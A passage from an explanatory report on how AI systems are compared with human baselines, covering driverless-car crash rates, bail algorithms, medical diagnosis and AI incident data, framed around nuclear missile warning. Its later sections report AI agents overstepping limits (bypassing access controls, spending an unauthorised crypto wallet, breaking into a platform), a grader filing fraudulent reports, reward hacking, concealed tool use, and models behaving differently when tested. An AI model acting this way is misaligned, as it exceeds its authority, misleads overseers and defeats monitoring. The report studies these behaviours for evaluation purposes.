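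Another option is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis did this in a planned way, too few to establish a benefit. In the 2026 update, pairs that divided the work compared more favourably with people working alone, and with the better of the person or the AI alone, than pairs that did not. This is a correlation across studies, so the division may not have caused the difference. In a warning centre, a program could compare a detected launch with announced tests and research flights while an officer checked with the radar site. If the officer made that check before seeing the program's conclusion, the two would be less likely to make the same mistake.

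## How driving, courts and medicine measure the human side

The most complete human baseline for any AI system comes from driving. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage and crashes. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

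| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply, such as 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. They allow for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the benchmark, which can be much larger.

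Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about three deaths over the distance they have driven, so even a fleet with no deaths would have barely enough miles to show that it was safer.

### How the benchmark changes the verdict

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles, but researchers have to decide which crashes and which miles to count.

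Researchers can measure human driving safety by counting crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless taxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the right human baseline is 3.3. Anyone who used 1.9 would conclude that a fleet as safe as human drivers was more than 75% worse.

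Crashes are also reported differently for driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, a federal order required operators of driverless cars to report almost any contact that caused damage, however slight, while police records mostly leave out minor scrapes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tried to correct for this in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They decided that in 78% of the crashes, the person would not have called.

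Applying the reasonable-person test reverses the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Only 64 of the 372 passed the test, which lowers Waymo's rate to 1.28, or 68% below the human rate. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is then 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

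Researchers can add unreported minor crashes to the human side instead of removing minor crashes from the machine's side. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2023), uses a government estimate that people don't report 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. If only 40% of damage-only crashes are reported, the true number is 1/0.4, or 2.5, times the recorded number. For injury crashes, the factor is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. But a study that recorded ordinary people's driving put the unreported share of damage-only crashes at 84%, which raises the factor to 6.25. The human rate for minor crashes therefore depends heavily on which estimate researchers choose.

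The injury benchmark in Waymo's published comparison includes the 32% correction. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks include no such correction, so they probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

Recording human drivers directly avoids having to estimate the crashes they didn't report. Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan did this for 5.6 million miles of ride-hailing in a city, with support from General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. They counted about 65 crashes per million miles, including minor ones, roughly 16 times the police-reported rate in the IIHS study. Waymo's rate, counting all 372 of its crashes, including scrapes, is almost 90% lower than the Michigan figure. The comparison is rough because the cities, years and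 definitions of a crash differ.

A human benchmark also has to match where the cars drive. Waymo's covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven little. It also gives more weight to the districts where the cars drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain why in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. During early testing in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas where people crashed less than the county average. After the taxi service opened, they drove more in dense areas, and the human benchmark for the same streets rose to over 30% above the county average. If a company moved its cars from streets where people crash often to streets where they crash less, but kept the old benchmark, the cars would look safer without having changed. The opposite move would make them look less safe.

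The table shows how these choices change the result. The fourth row is a deliberate mismatch, and so is the last.

| Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Rates per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, all cities | Waymo's | 0.67 and 3.77 | −82% |
| Injury, all cities | Waymo's, without unreported crashes | 0.67 and 2.56 | −74% |
| Injury, San Francisco | Waymo's, San Francisco | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% |
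| Injury, San Francisco | Waymo's, Phoenix | 0.67 and 1.95 | −66% |
| Injury, San Francisco | Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 and 1.27 | −76% |
| Police-reportable, San Francisco | Teoh and colleagues | 1.56 and 2.40 | −35% |
| Police-reportable, all cities | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 and 4.06 | −68% |
| All reported, all cities | Teoh and colleagues, police-reported only | 7.4 and 4.06 | +83% |

For San Francisco alone, estimates made with reasonable methods range from 35% to 90% fewer crashes. This is much wider than the statistical interval of 79% to 85% for injuries in all cities. More driving would narrow the interval but not the range, which comes from the choice of method.

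The 35% probably understates Waymo's advantage. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco have injury crashes at almost the same rate, 1.33 and 1.27 per million miles, but Phoenix has about three times as many crashes without recorded injuries. One likely reason is that California's police forces must send reports of injury crashes to the state database but needn't send reports of damage-only ones, and some send few or none. Arizona also requires drivers to report crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. If San Francisco had the same ratio of all crashes to injury crashes as Phoenix, its human crash rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and Waymo's would be about 65% lower.

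The 90% may be too high. Waymo's estimate of the injury rate for human drivers in San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS estimate. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported injuries and adding 30% for busy streets would raise it only from 1.27 to about 2.4. The rest of the gap may be because the IIHS figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, or because the mileage data are poor. Teoh and colleagues note that the official estimate of human mileage there changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

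Small samples can mislead too. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there.

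### Empty cars and different mistakes

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt. Waymo's cars often travel empty between passengers, and they were empty in about half of the 64 police-reportable crashes. Jang (2026) measured the effect for driverless cars in general in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Among crashes above a minimum severity, 28% of driverless-car crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driver crashes. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash hurts someone.

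Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on what the baseline is for. Someone deciding whether to allow the taxis should count the benefit of empty cars, because a person who isn't in the car can't be hurt, but someone asking whether the program drives better than people should remove that benefit. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty cars aren't the main reason for the company's results.

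Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. Jang compared types of crashes without using mileage, which most companies don't publish. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for people. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

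That ratio uses the number of times a car is hit from behind as a substitute for how much it drives, a method called quasi-induced exposure. The method fails if the program brakes in a way that makes other people hit it more often. Scanlon and colleagues think this method is probably unsuitable for driverless cars for this sort of reason. Exposure is also hard to measure in nuclear warning, but the method would work there only if neither the officers nor the program could influence the substitute.

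### The average driver or an attentive one

Human crash statistics include drivers who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, so beating the human average may be too easy a test. Streetsblog USA (2026) raised this objection in its coverage of the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues also distinguish between how people actually drive and how well they could drive, and consider both comparisons legitimate.

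Waymo's researchers have also used a stricter standard called NIEON, a model of how a driver would respond if they were not impaired and had their eyes on the conflict. Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo based the model's response timing on surprise. A driver expects other road users to behave in a certain way, and begins to respond once there is enough evidence that one of them isn't doing so. The model responds later to a car that drifts slowly out of its lane than to one that swerves, because the evidence builds up more slowly. This is more realistic than using the same reaction time in every situation, which would be too slow in some and impossibly fast in others.

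The researchers then tested the attentive-driver model and Waymo's program in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 simulations where another road user started the conflict, the model avoided 10 collisions (62.5%) and Waymo's program avoided 12 (75%), a difference of only two cases. Waymo's advantage is far larger in the comparison with average drivers on real roads, partly because that average includes people who never saw the danger.

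Nobody can check the model of an attentive driver against the crash rate of real attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive. Waymo gives this as its reason for using all drivers in its main comparison. Insurance data offer a partial alternative. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so comparing them with newer cars that have better safety equipment hardly changed the result.

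In nuclear warning, the average standard suits a state that wants to know what would change if it installed an AI. The baseline is then the crews it actually has, including tired ones and the occasional officer asleep on duty. If the state could get the same improvement by letting crews sleep, the fair comparison is the attentive standard, meaning a rested crew. A warning centre could measure both baselines better than a road authority can, because it knows who was on duty and for how long. It would still have to rely on exercises for the difficult alarms, just as Waymo relied on simulated crashes.

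### When the company does the counting

Waymo benefits if its cars look safe, and its employees wrote most of the benchmark papers. Independent researchers can check the results because Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage. They can't do the same for other companies, which the federal order doesn't require to report mileage. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had released enough data for a rigorous comparison, and they called for independent oversight and for companies to publish their benchmarks in advance. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about driverless cars in general, since the companies that publish are likely to be those with good results. The same selection bias affects collections of near misses.

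The IIHS study is the best independent check so far, and it supports Waymo's main claim, though its overall figure is smaller. It isn't fully independent, because it uses Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. The study's researchers had also worked with Waymo's on a list of good practices for such comparisons, *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025). Such cooperation makes methods easier to compare, but it leaves fewer outsiders to question them.

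Crash descriptions are a weak source of evidence because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the descriptions and compared its answers with separate data on which part of each car was hit. Of 26 crashes where those data showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the model recognised only 7. Jang attributes this to how the operators tell the story. In about 18% of the crashes where an airbag deployed, the description also never mentioned the airbag, so the model judged the crash too minor to report to police.

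A more serious risk is bad data about the machine, which can make the comparison unreliable even when the human benchmark is carefully measured, as Cruise's was. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The company stopped driverless operations that month, and regulators later found that it had not fully reported the crash.

A military command that tested its own warning AI would have similar incentives and far more secrecy. Outsiders judge NORAD by alarm counts that NORAD supplied, and they cannot compare those counts with the original records. An independent team with security clearance could do for a warning centre what Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, by reading the description of every alarm and classifying it without relying on the command's own labels.

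### From the road to the warning centre

Several of the corrections for driving would work for alarms. A computer can log each of its mistakes, however brief, while officers may correct theirs in seconds without writing anything down. Comparing the two records directly would make the computer look worse, as counting every scrape did for Waymo. In both fields, a falling count may also reflect only a change in definition. The federal order raised its damage threshold in 2025, and the Pentagon redefined its emergency conferences in 1980.

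Just as the driving benchmark is adjusted for busy streets, a benchmark for officers judging alarms would need adjusting for crises, when alarms are harder to judge. Researchers can adjust the driving benchmark because they know roughly how often people crash in each part of San Francisco. But nobody knows how often officers would misjudge alarms during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, so an analyst couldn't tell how large the adjustment should be.

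Driving also has far more exposure than nuclear warning ever will. The human side of the IIHS comparison covers 222 billion miles and about 900,000 vehicles in crashes, while the NORAD log has 999 evaluated alarms, none of them a real attack. And a crash is easy to observe, whichever side made the mistake.

Harm is also distributed differently in driving than in nuclear warning. A driverless taxi fleet can make new kinds of mistakes and still save many lives, because each crash affects only a few people and engineers can correct the program afterwards. In nuclear warning, a single new kind of mistake could do more harm than all the old mistakes the system prevented.

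### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Judges have made millions of bail decisions, choosing whether a defendant goes home before trial or waits in jail, but each decision determines whether anyone can check it. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back and whether police arrested them again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes its best-known description, in which the outcomes are "themselves a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers".

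Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those miss their court date. A program that learns from these records will estimate a 20% risk for anyone with that file. But the judge may have jailed the other 40 because of something the file doesn't contain, such as their behaviour in the courtroom. If half of those 40 would have missed court, 32 defendants would miss court if everyone were released, not the 20 the program predicts. Without any assumption about the 40, the number could be anything from 12 to 52.

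*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that researchers can fill in the missing outcomes only by relying on assumptions that nobody can verify. Many standard corrections assume that every type of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is unreasonable when experts agree that certain people should never go free. It proposes treating the experts as correct in cases where they are very confident. This may be sensible for training a program, but it would make a comparison between people and the program unfair, because it makes people right by definition in the cases where a shared human error would be hardest to notice.

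Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around part of the problem. In New York City, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known. A program then chose which of them to jail in addition to those the lenient judges had jailed, until the total matched the number a stricter judge would jail. The researchers compared the program's results with the stricter judges'.

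With invented numbers, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 136 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 the program considers riskiest | 800 | 120 |

The strict judge and the program each jail 100 more people than the lenient judge, but the strict judge prevents 44 missed court dates and the program prevents 60. No one has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because everyone in the last row actually went free.

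The method needs the two judges to have similar cases, so random assignment matters. It can test only a program that is stricter than the lenient judge, because nobody knows what the people that judge jailed would have done if released. The program also starts with the lenient judge's first 100 decisions to jail someone, including any good ones based on information outside the file. The table therefore compares a judge plus a program against a judge alone, and doesn't show how the program would do by itself.

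The best-known results come from a further simulation in which the program could rank all defendants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports up to 24.7% less crime with the same number of people in jail, or up to 41.9% fewer people in jail with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York's law required judges to consider. The simulation also had to estimate outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, using similar people whom judges had released, so its figures are less reliable than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, which also favoured the program.

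How much the missing information matters depends on how judges decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes earlier research in which simple decision trees using a few cues could reproduce British judges' bail decisions. If judges mostly follow a few facts in the file, they have little private knowledge that the program lacks. But a judge may care about things the score leaves out, such as whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed, so a program that predicts missed court dates better than the judge isn't necessarily better at the judge's whole task.

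Later researchers have tried to claim only what the data can support. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan set limits on what the missing outcomes could be instead of guessing single values. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour. This conclusion is weaker than a single percentage for how much crime a program would prevent, but it needs fewer assumptions.

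A randomised trial can remove more of the uncertainty. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided in which cases a judge would receive a defendant's risk score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, showed that such a trial can compare errors even when some outcomes are missing. In a simplified version where the judge either jails or releases people, the number wrongly jailed is

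wrongly jailed = (all who would have behaved if released) − (released and behaved).

Nobody knows the first number on the right, but it should be about the same in both groups because the cases that came with a score were chosen at random. It therefore cancels out when researchers subtract one group's errors from the other's. The second number is in the court records, so researchers can tell whether the score leads judges to jail fewer people wrongly without knowing how many they jail wrongly in total.

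The scores did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and following the scores alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. This seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, but their program had learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Wisconsin score was a simple points system with nine inputs, and the studies took place in different courts. Together they suggest that whether an algorithm beats a judge depends on the particular algorithm and judge.

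Missing outcomes are less of a problem for officers who judge alarms. Whether they dismiss an alarm or put forces on alert and wait, they find out within about half an hour if missiles were coming. The problem returns when the warning is about an adversary's intentions. If a state expects an attack and sends its bombers into the air, and no attack comes, the warning may have been false or the bombers may have deterred the enemy. Anyone who used past crises to train a program or grade human advisers would have to assume one or the other.

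The comparison of lenient and strict judges might also work in a warning centre, because alarms go to whichever crew is on duty, much as cases go to whichever judge is sitting. With full records, researchers could compare crews that called conferences readily with crews that seldom did, and learn how many unnecessary conferences caution produces. But they couldn't learn how many attacks a more relaxed crew would miss, because no crew has ever faced a real attack. A randomised trial of AI advice would have the same limit unless it included simulated attacks.

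### Doctors without their usual tools

In June 2025, Microsoft researchers announced that an AI system had been four times as accurate as doctors in diagnosing difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes how they turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test, which is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. The doctor or program starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests at a price, and then gives a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model to imitate a panel of doctors, was right in 80% of cases. The doctors were right in 20% and spent more on tests. When set up for maximum accuracy, the system was right in 85.5%.

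The doctors were generalists, and the researchers had told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. The rule made sense because a search could have turned up the published case and its answer. But doctors who meet a baffling illness normally look things up, ask a colleague or send the patient to a specialist. The 20% measures what a generalist can do from memory, which is a poor counterfactual baseline for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system.

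An earlier study by Google researchers, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), gives some idea of how much tools matter. Clinicians working without help included the right diagnosis in their list of ten possibilities in 33.6% of cases, and the language model did so in 59.1%. With search engines and standard medical references, clinicians reached 44.4%, closing about two fifths of the gap. Clinicians who used the model reached 51.7%, better than with search but worse than the model alone, which fits the wider evidence on people advised by a machine.

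Tools would probably have narrowed the gap between Microsoft's system and the doctors too, but even if they had doubled the doctors' score, it would have been 40% against the system's 80%. Testing the doctors without tools makes "four times as accurate" an unreliable measure of the system's advantage, but it doesn't make it likely that ordinary doctors with a search engine would have outscored the system. It is harder to guess how specialists would have done.

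Other studies have let doctors use their normal tools. In a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh at Stanford, 50 doctors worked through written cases with their usual references, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A month after Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of nearly 40,000 real patient visits. Clinicians worked as usual, and some also had an AI that warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the AI, but patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

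A company had a product to promote in the Nairobi study, and a 16% reduction is less striking than a fourfold advantage. But the result is much closer to what a clinic needs to know, because the study compared existing practice with existing practice plus AI. It also involved ordinary patients, most of whom are easier to diagnose than the cases in a medical journal.

A test of warning officers could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake. An engineer might show officers and a program the same satellite data, forbid telephone calls so that everyone has identical information, and find that the program does better. In June 1980, officers rejected the false missiles largely because they could telephone other command posts and check other sensors. A test that ruled this out would miss much of the skill it was supposed to measure. Giving the program every sensor feed and the officers only one would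 be just as unfair. Equal information is right for testing which of them reasons better, but a test used to decide whether to delegate the job should give each side what it would have on duty.

The choice of cases also matters in the nuclear comparison. Every patient in Microsoft's test had a disease that was hard to identify, so the test couldn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare illness in someone with a common cold. Every alarm in the nuclear record was false, so the record can't show how often officers would recognize a real attack. Doctors can fill the gap in their evidence by testing a system on ordinary patients, as the clinics in Nairobi did, but warning officers have to rely on simulated attacks.

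## Incident reports and test scores for AI systems

Public evidence about AI errors comes mostly from incident lists and test scores. The lists have much the same faults as the collections of nuclear near misses. The scores are better evidence, but it's easy to read too much into them.

### Who decides what counts as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI then set up a public page describing cases in which its agents had done things nobody authorised. By mid-October the page had 19 cases, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent got round the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made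 a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it.

OpenAI finds these cases, describes them, labels the worst ones "critical" and decides which to publish. Journalists depend heavily on what it releases. When Fortune asked which government's website the agent had entered, the company did not immediately respond. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), the six cases published in September were the first under a new disclosure framework. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was still developing the framework with dozens of regulators. For now, outsiders can't tell whether a case is missing because OpenAI considered it too minor, found it too embarrassing, or never discovered it.

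Some cases went undiscovered for a while. Most of the 19 happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. If OpenAI had been checking a fifth of its runs and now checks all of them, the number of known cases would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. Similarly, NORAD's count of evaluated alarms rose partly because its sensors and criteria changed.

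Outside evaluators select cases too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from the evaluation group METR, includes 18 incidents from METR's own tests but leaves out some of the cheating found in those tests. None of the agents on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to get on the list.

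User complaints are another source. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints about agents from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from two online forums. A language model sorted them and rated 3.4% as severe and 41% as negligible. The collectors describe the complaints as reports, not verified events. The 3.4% is a share of complaints, mostly from places where programmers gather, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents cause severe harm.

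In one respect, AI records are better than anything historians have for nuclear near misses, because companies can log every run, including what the model wrote while working. In OpenAI's logs, the agent with the cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". For the captain of B-59, historians have only the conflicting memories of other people on board. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that neither reading a model's written reasoning nor asking the model afterwards reliably exposed cheating, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests.

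### Nineteen cases out of how many?

Nobody can turn OpenAI's 19 cases into a rate without knowing how many runs they came from. If OpenAI caught every case, agents misbehaved about once in 500 runs if there were 10,000 runs, or about once in 500,000 if there were 10 million. If OpenAI caught only one case in ten, the true rates would be ten times higher.

The AI security company Gray Swan directly measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using a test in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's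 GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One of OpenAI's models has the best score in Gray Swan's test, though OpenAI's list on its own might suggest that its agents were unusually untrustworthy. The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because most of the 19 cases involve models from before the summer, and newer ones may behave better. A company that publishes its failures also looks worse than one that doesn't, just as the United States looks more accident-prone than countries that release less about their nuclear forces.

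Neither source measures how well a model would judge a missile warning. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. A test showing that a model rarely cheats on office tasks doesn't match the claim that it is safe in a warning centre. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that cheating when little is at stake is a sign of trouble when more is. That is plausible, and cheating does carry over between tasks to some extent. In Vaid's (2026) experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a teammate get away with a cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But these results only concern cheating, and an honest program can still mistake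 sunlight for a missile.

### What a measured rate leaves out

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of all scenarios, by the zero-failure formula used for the NORAD log. Repeating each scenario five times measures how consistently the model behaves in that situation, but not how it behaves in situations the researchers didn't think of.

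Testers also decide what to count and how hard to look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) compares three audits of agents doing cybersecurity exercises. The US standards agency, NIST, found cheating in 0.3% of logs, another team found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed and 10 of those involve cheating, the rate is 10% of attempts but 25% of successes. The models, tasks and detection methods also differed. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

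UK AISI's figures need the same caution. It found attempted cheating in 67 of 475 runs by GPT-5.4 (14.1%) and in 7.8% of runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the lowest rate among five models. UK AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. A monitor's reports can also be false. In one of OpenAI's published cases, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports of what it had found. One remedy is to plant opportunities to cheat whose use a simple program can detect with certainty, as Efroni did in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). The resulting count is reliable only for the kinds of cheating the testers planted.

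Sometimes an apparent error comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was supposed to show its own ability at chess. Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, it used the program in none of five games. With so few games, the true rate under the new wording could be as high as 45%, but it is very unlikely to be near the original 100%. The result doesn't excuse the model for failing to mention the chess program, but it does mean that anyone comparing an AI system with warning officers must give both equally clear instructions. Otherwise, the comparison may reflect differences in the instructions rather than in performance.

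A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than it does in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 92% of tests, its measured rate will be 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. The 10% and 92% are invented, and Astra's low rate may be genuine, but the score alone isn't enough to tell. Recognising a test could also make a model cheat more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training rewarded agents for cheats that automated graders missed. Agents trained this way might cheat more when they expect a grader. People behave differently in exercises too, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison, though not necessarily equally.

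AI models change quickly, which limits how long their test results stay valid. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on November 12, 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon six days later. Their cheating rates in Gray Swan's test were 18.6% and 8.0%, respectively. NORAD's crews and equipment also changed between 1977 and 1983, but never all at once. A military command could keep test results valid for longer by freezing one version of a program, but it would then be running an ageing program against new missiles.

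### A thousand copies of one judge

A thousand runs of a model look like a far larger sample than any group of officers could provide. But as with the AI players in the war games, every copy has the same faults, so they can all fail from a common cause. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* judges carry about as much information as

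*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ* and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth two independent judges. Ten officers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are worth about five. Nobody has measured either correlation for missile warnings, and officers who trained together and share a display might do no better than the copies. Still, asking a thousand copies to vote on an alarm could add very little safety.

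It could add even less if the copies can read one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating is different from misjudging an alarm, but a designer who wants several programs to check one another should probably use different models and hide their conclusions from one another until all have finished.

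### Why replaying Petrov's night proves little

Data from the famous near misses is a flawed test for comparing a language model with people, because the model may have learned the outcomes from its training text. Books, articles and films have told the story of Petrov's five missiles for decades, so a model that correctly rejects the alarm may be recalling the story rather than judging the evidence. Coding tests have the same problem. OpenAI now recommends against relying on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, partly because the answers have leaked into training data.

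Changing the names and dates in a replayed near miss helps only a little. The plot is still recognisable, and officers who take the test will probably have heard of Petrov too. A program that always reported no attack would still get full marks, as would most of the people in the original incidents, so the replay can't separate good judges from bad ones among either AI systems or people.

A more informative version would use pairs of cases. One case would keep the original evidence. In the other, radar would confirm the launches and more missiles would follow, so the alarm would be real. A model reciting history would get the first case right and the second wrong. The pairs would have to stay secret to keep them out of the next model's training data.

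### What a better test would contain

Most of the alarms in the test should be new. People who don't build the program could write them from sensor physics and maintenance records rather than accounts of past incidents, and keep them private, as Gray Swan does with its scenarios. They could also reserve whole types of fault for the test. If engineers developed the program using false alarms caused by sunlight and falling debris, the test should include failed chips and misrouted exercise data, because the next serious false alarm may well have a cause that nobody has planned for.

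The test also needs simulated attacks, including small ones, attacks that begin just after an equipment fault, and attacks during a crisis. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need to run about 300 simulated attacks without a miss. These attacks would have to differ in more than the number of missiles. Neither the officers nor the program should have information about what share of the alarms is real.

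A program is in one way easier to test than a crew, because engineers can safely feed it an unannounced attack as long as its output isn't connected to anything. Doing the same to officers would be too dangerous. Engineers could run the program beside the live system for months and mix invented attacks into copies of the real sensor data, which would make the test much harder for the program to recognise. The officers would have to judge the same alarms in an announced exercise, and the testers should report this unavoidable difference. Simulated people would be cheaper than officers, but Kulveit and colleagues caution that language models imitating people probably show too little fatigue and bias, which a human baseline is supposed to capture.

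No test of this kind can include an attack that its designers failed to imagine. Companies that make ordinary products find such gaps after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI examines users' responses to its models to look for unknown failures. A warning program could learn from real false alarms in the same way, but everyone hopes there will never be a real attack for it to learn from.

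### What testers should report about people

Even a well-designed comparison is hard to judge if the testers don't describe the people in it. The most detailed standard for this is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It lists what AI companies should publish, including details of the human baseline, when they test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

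| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
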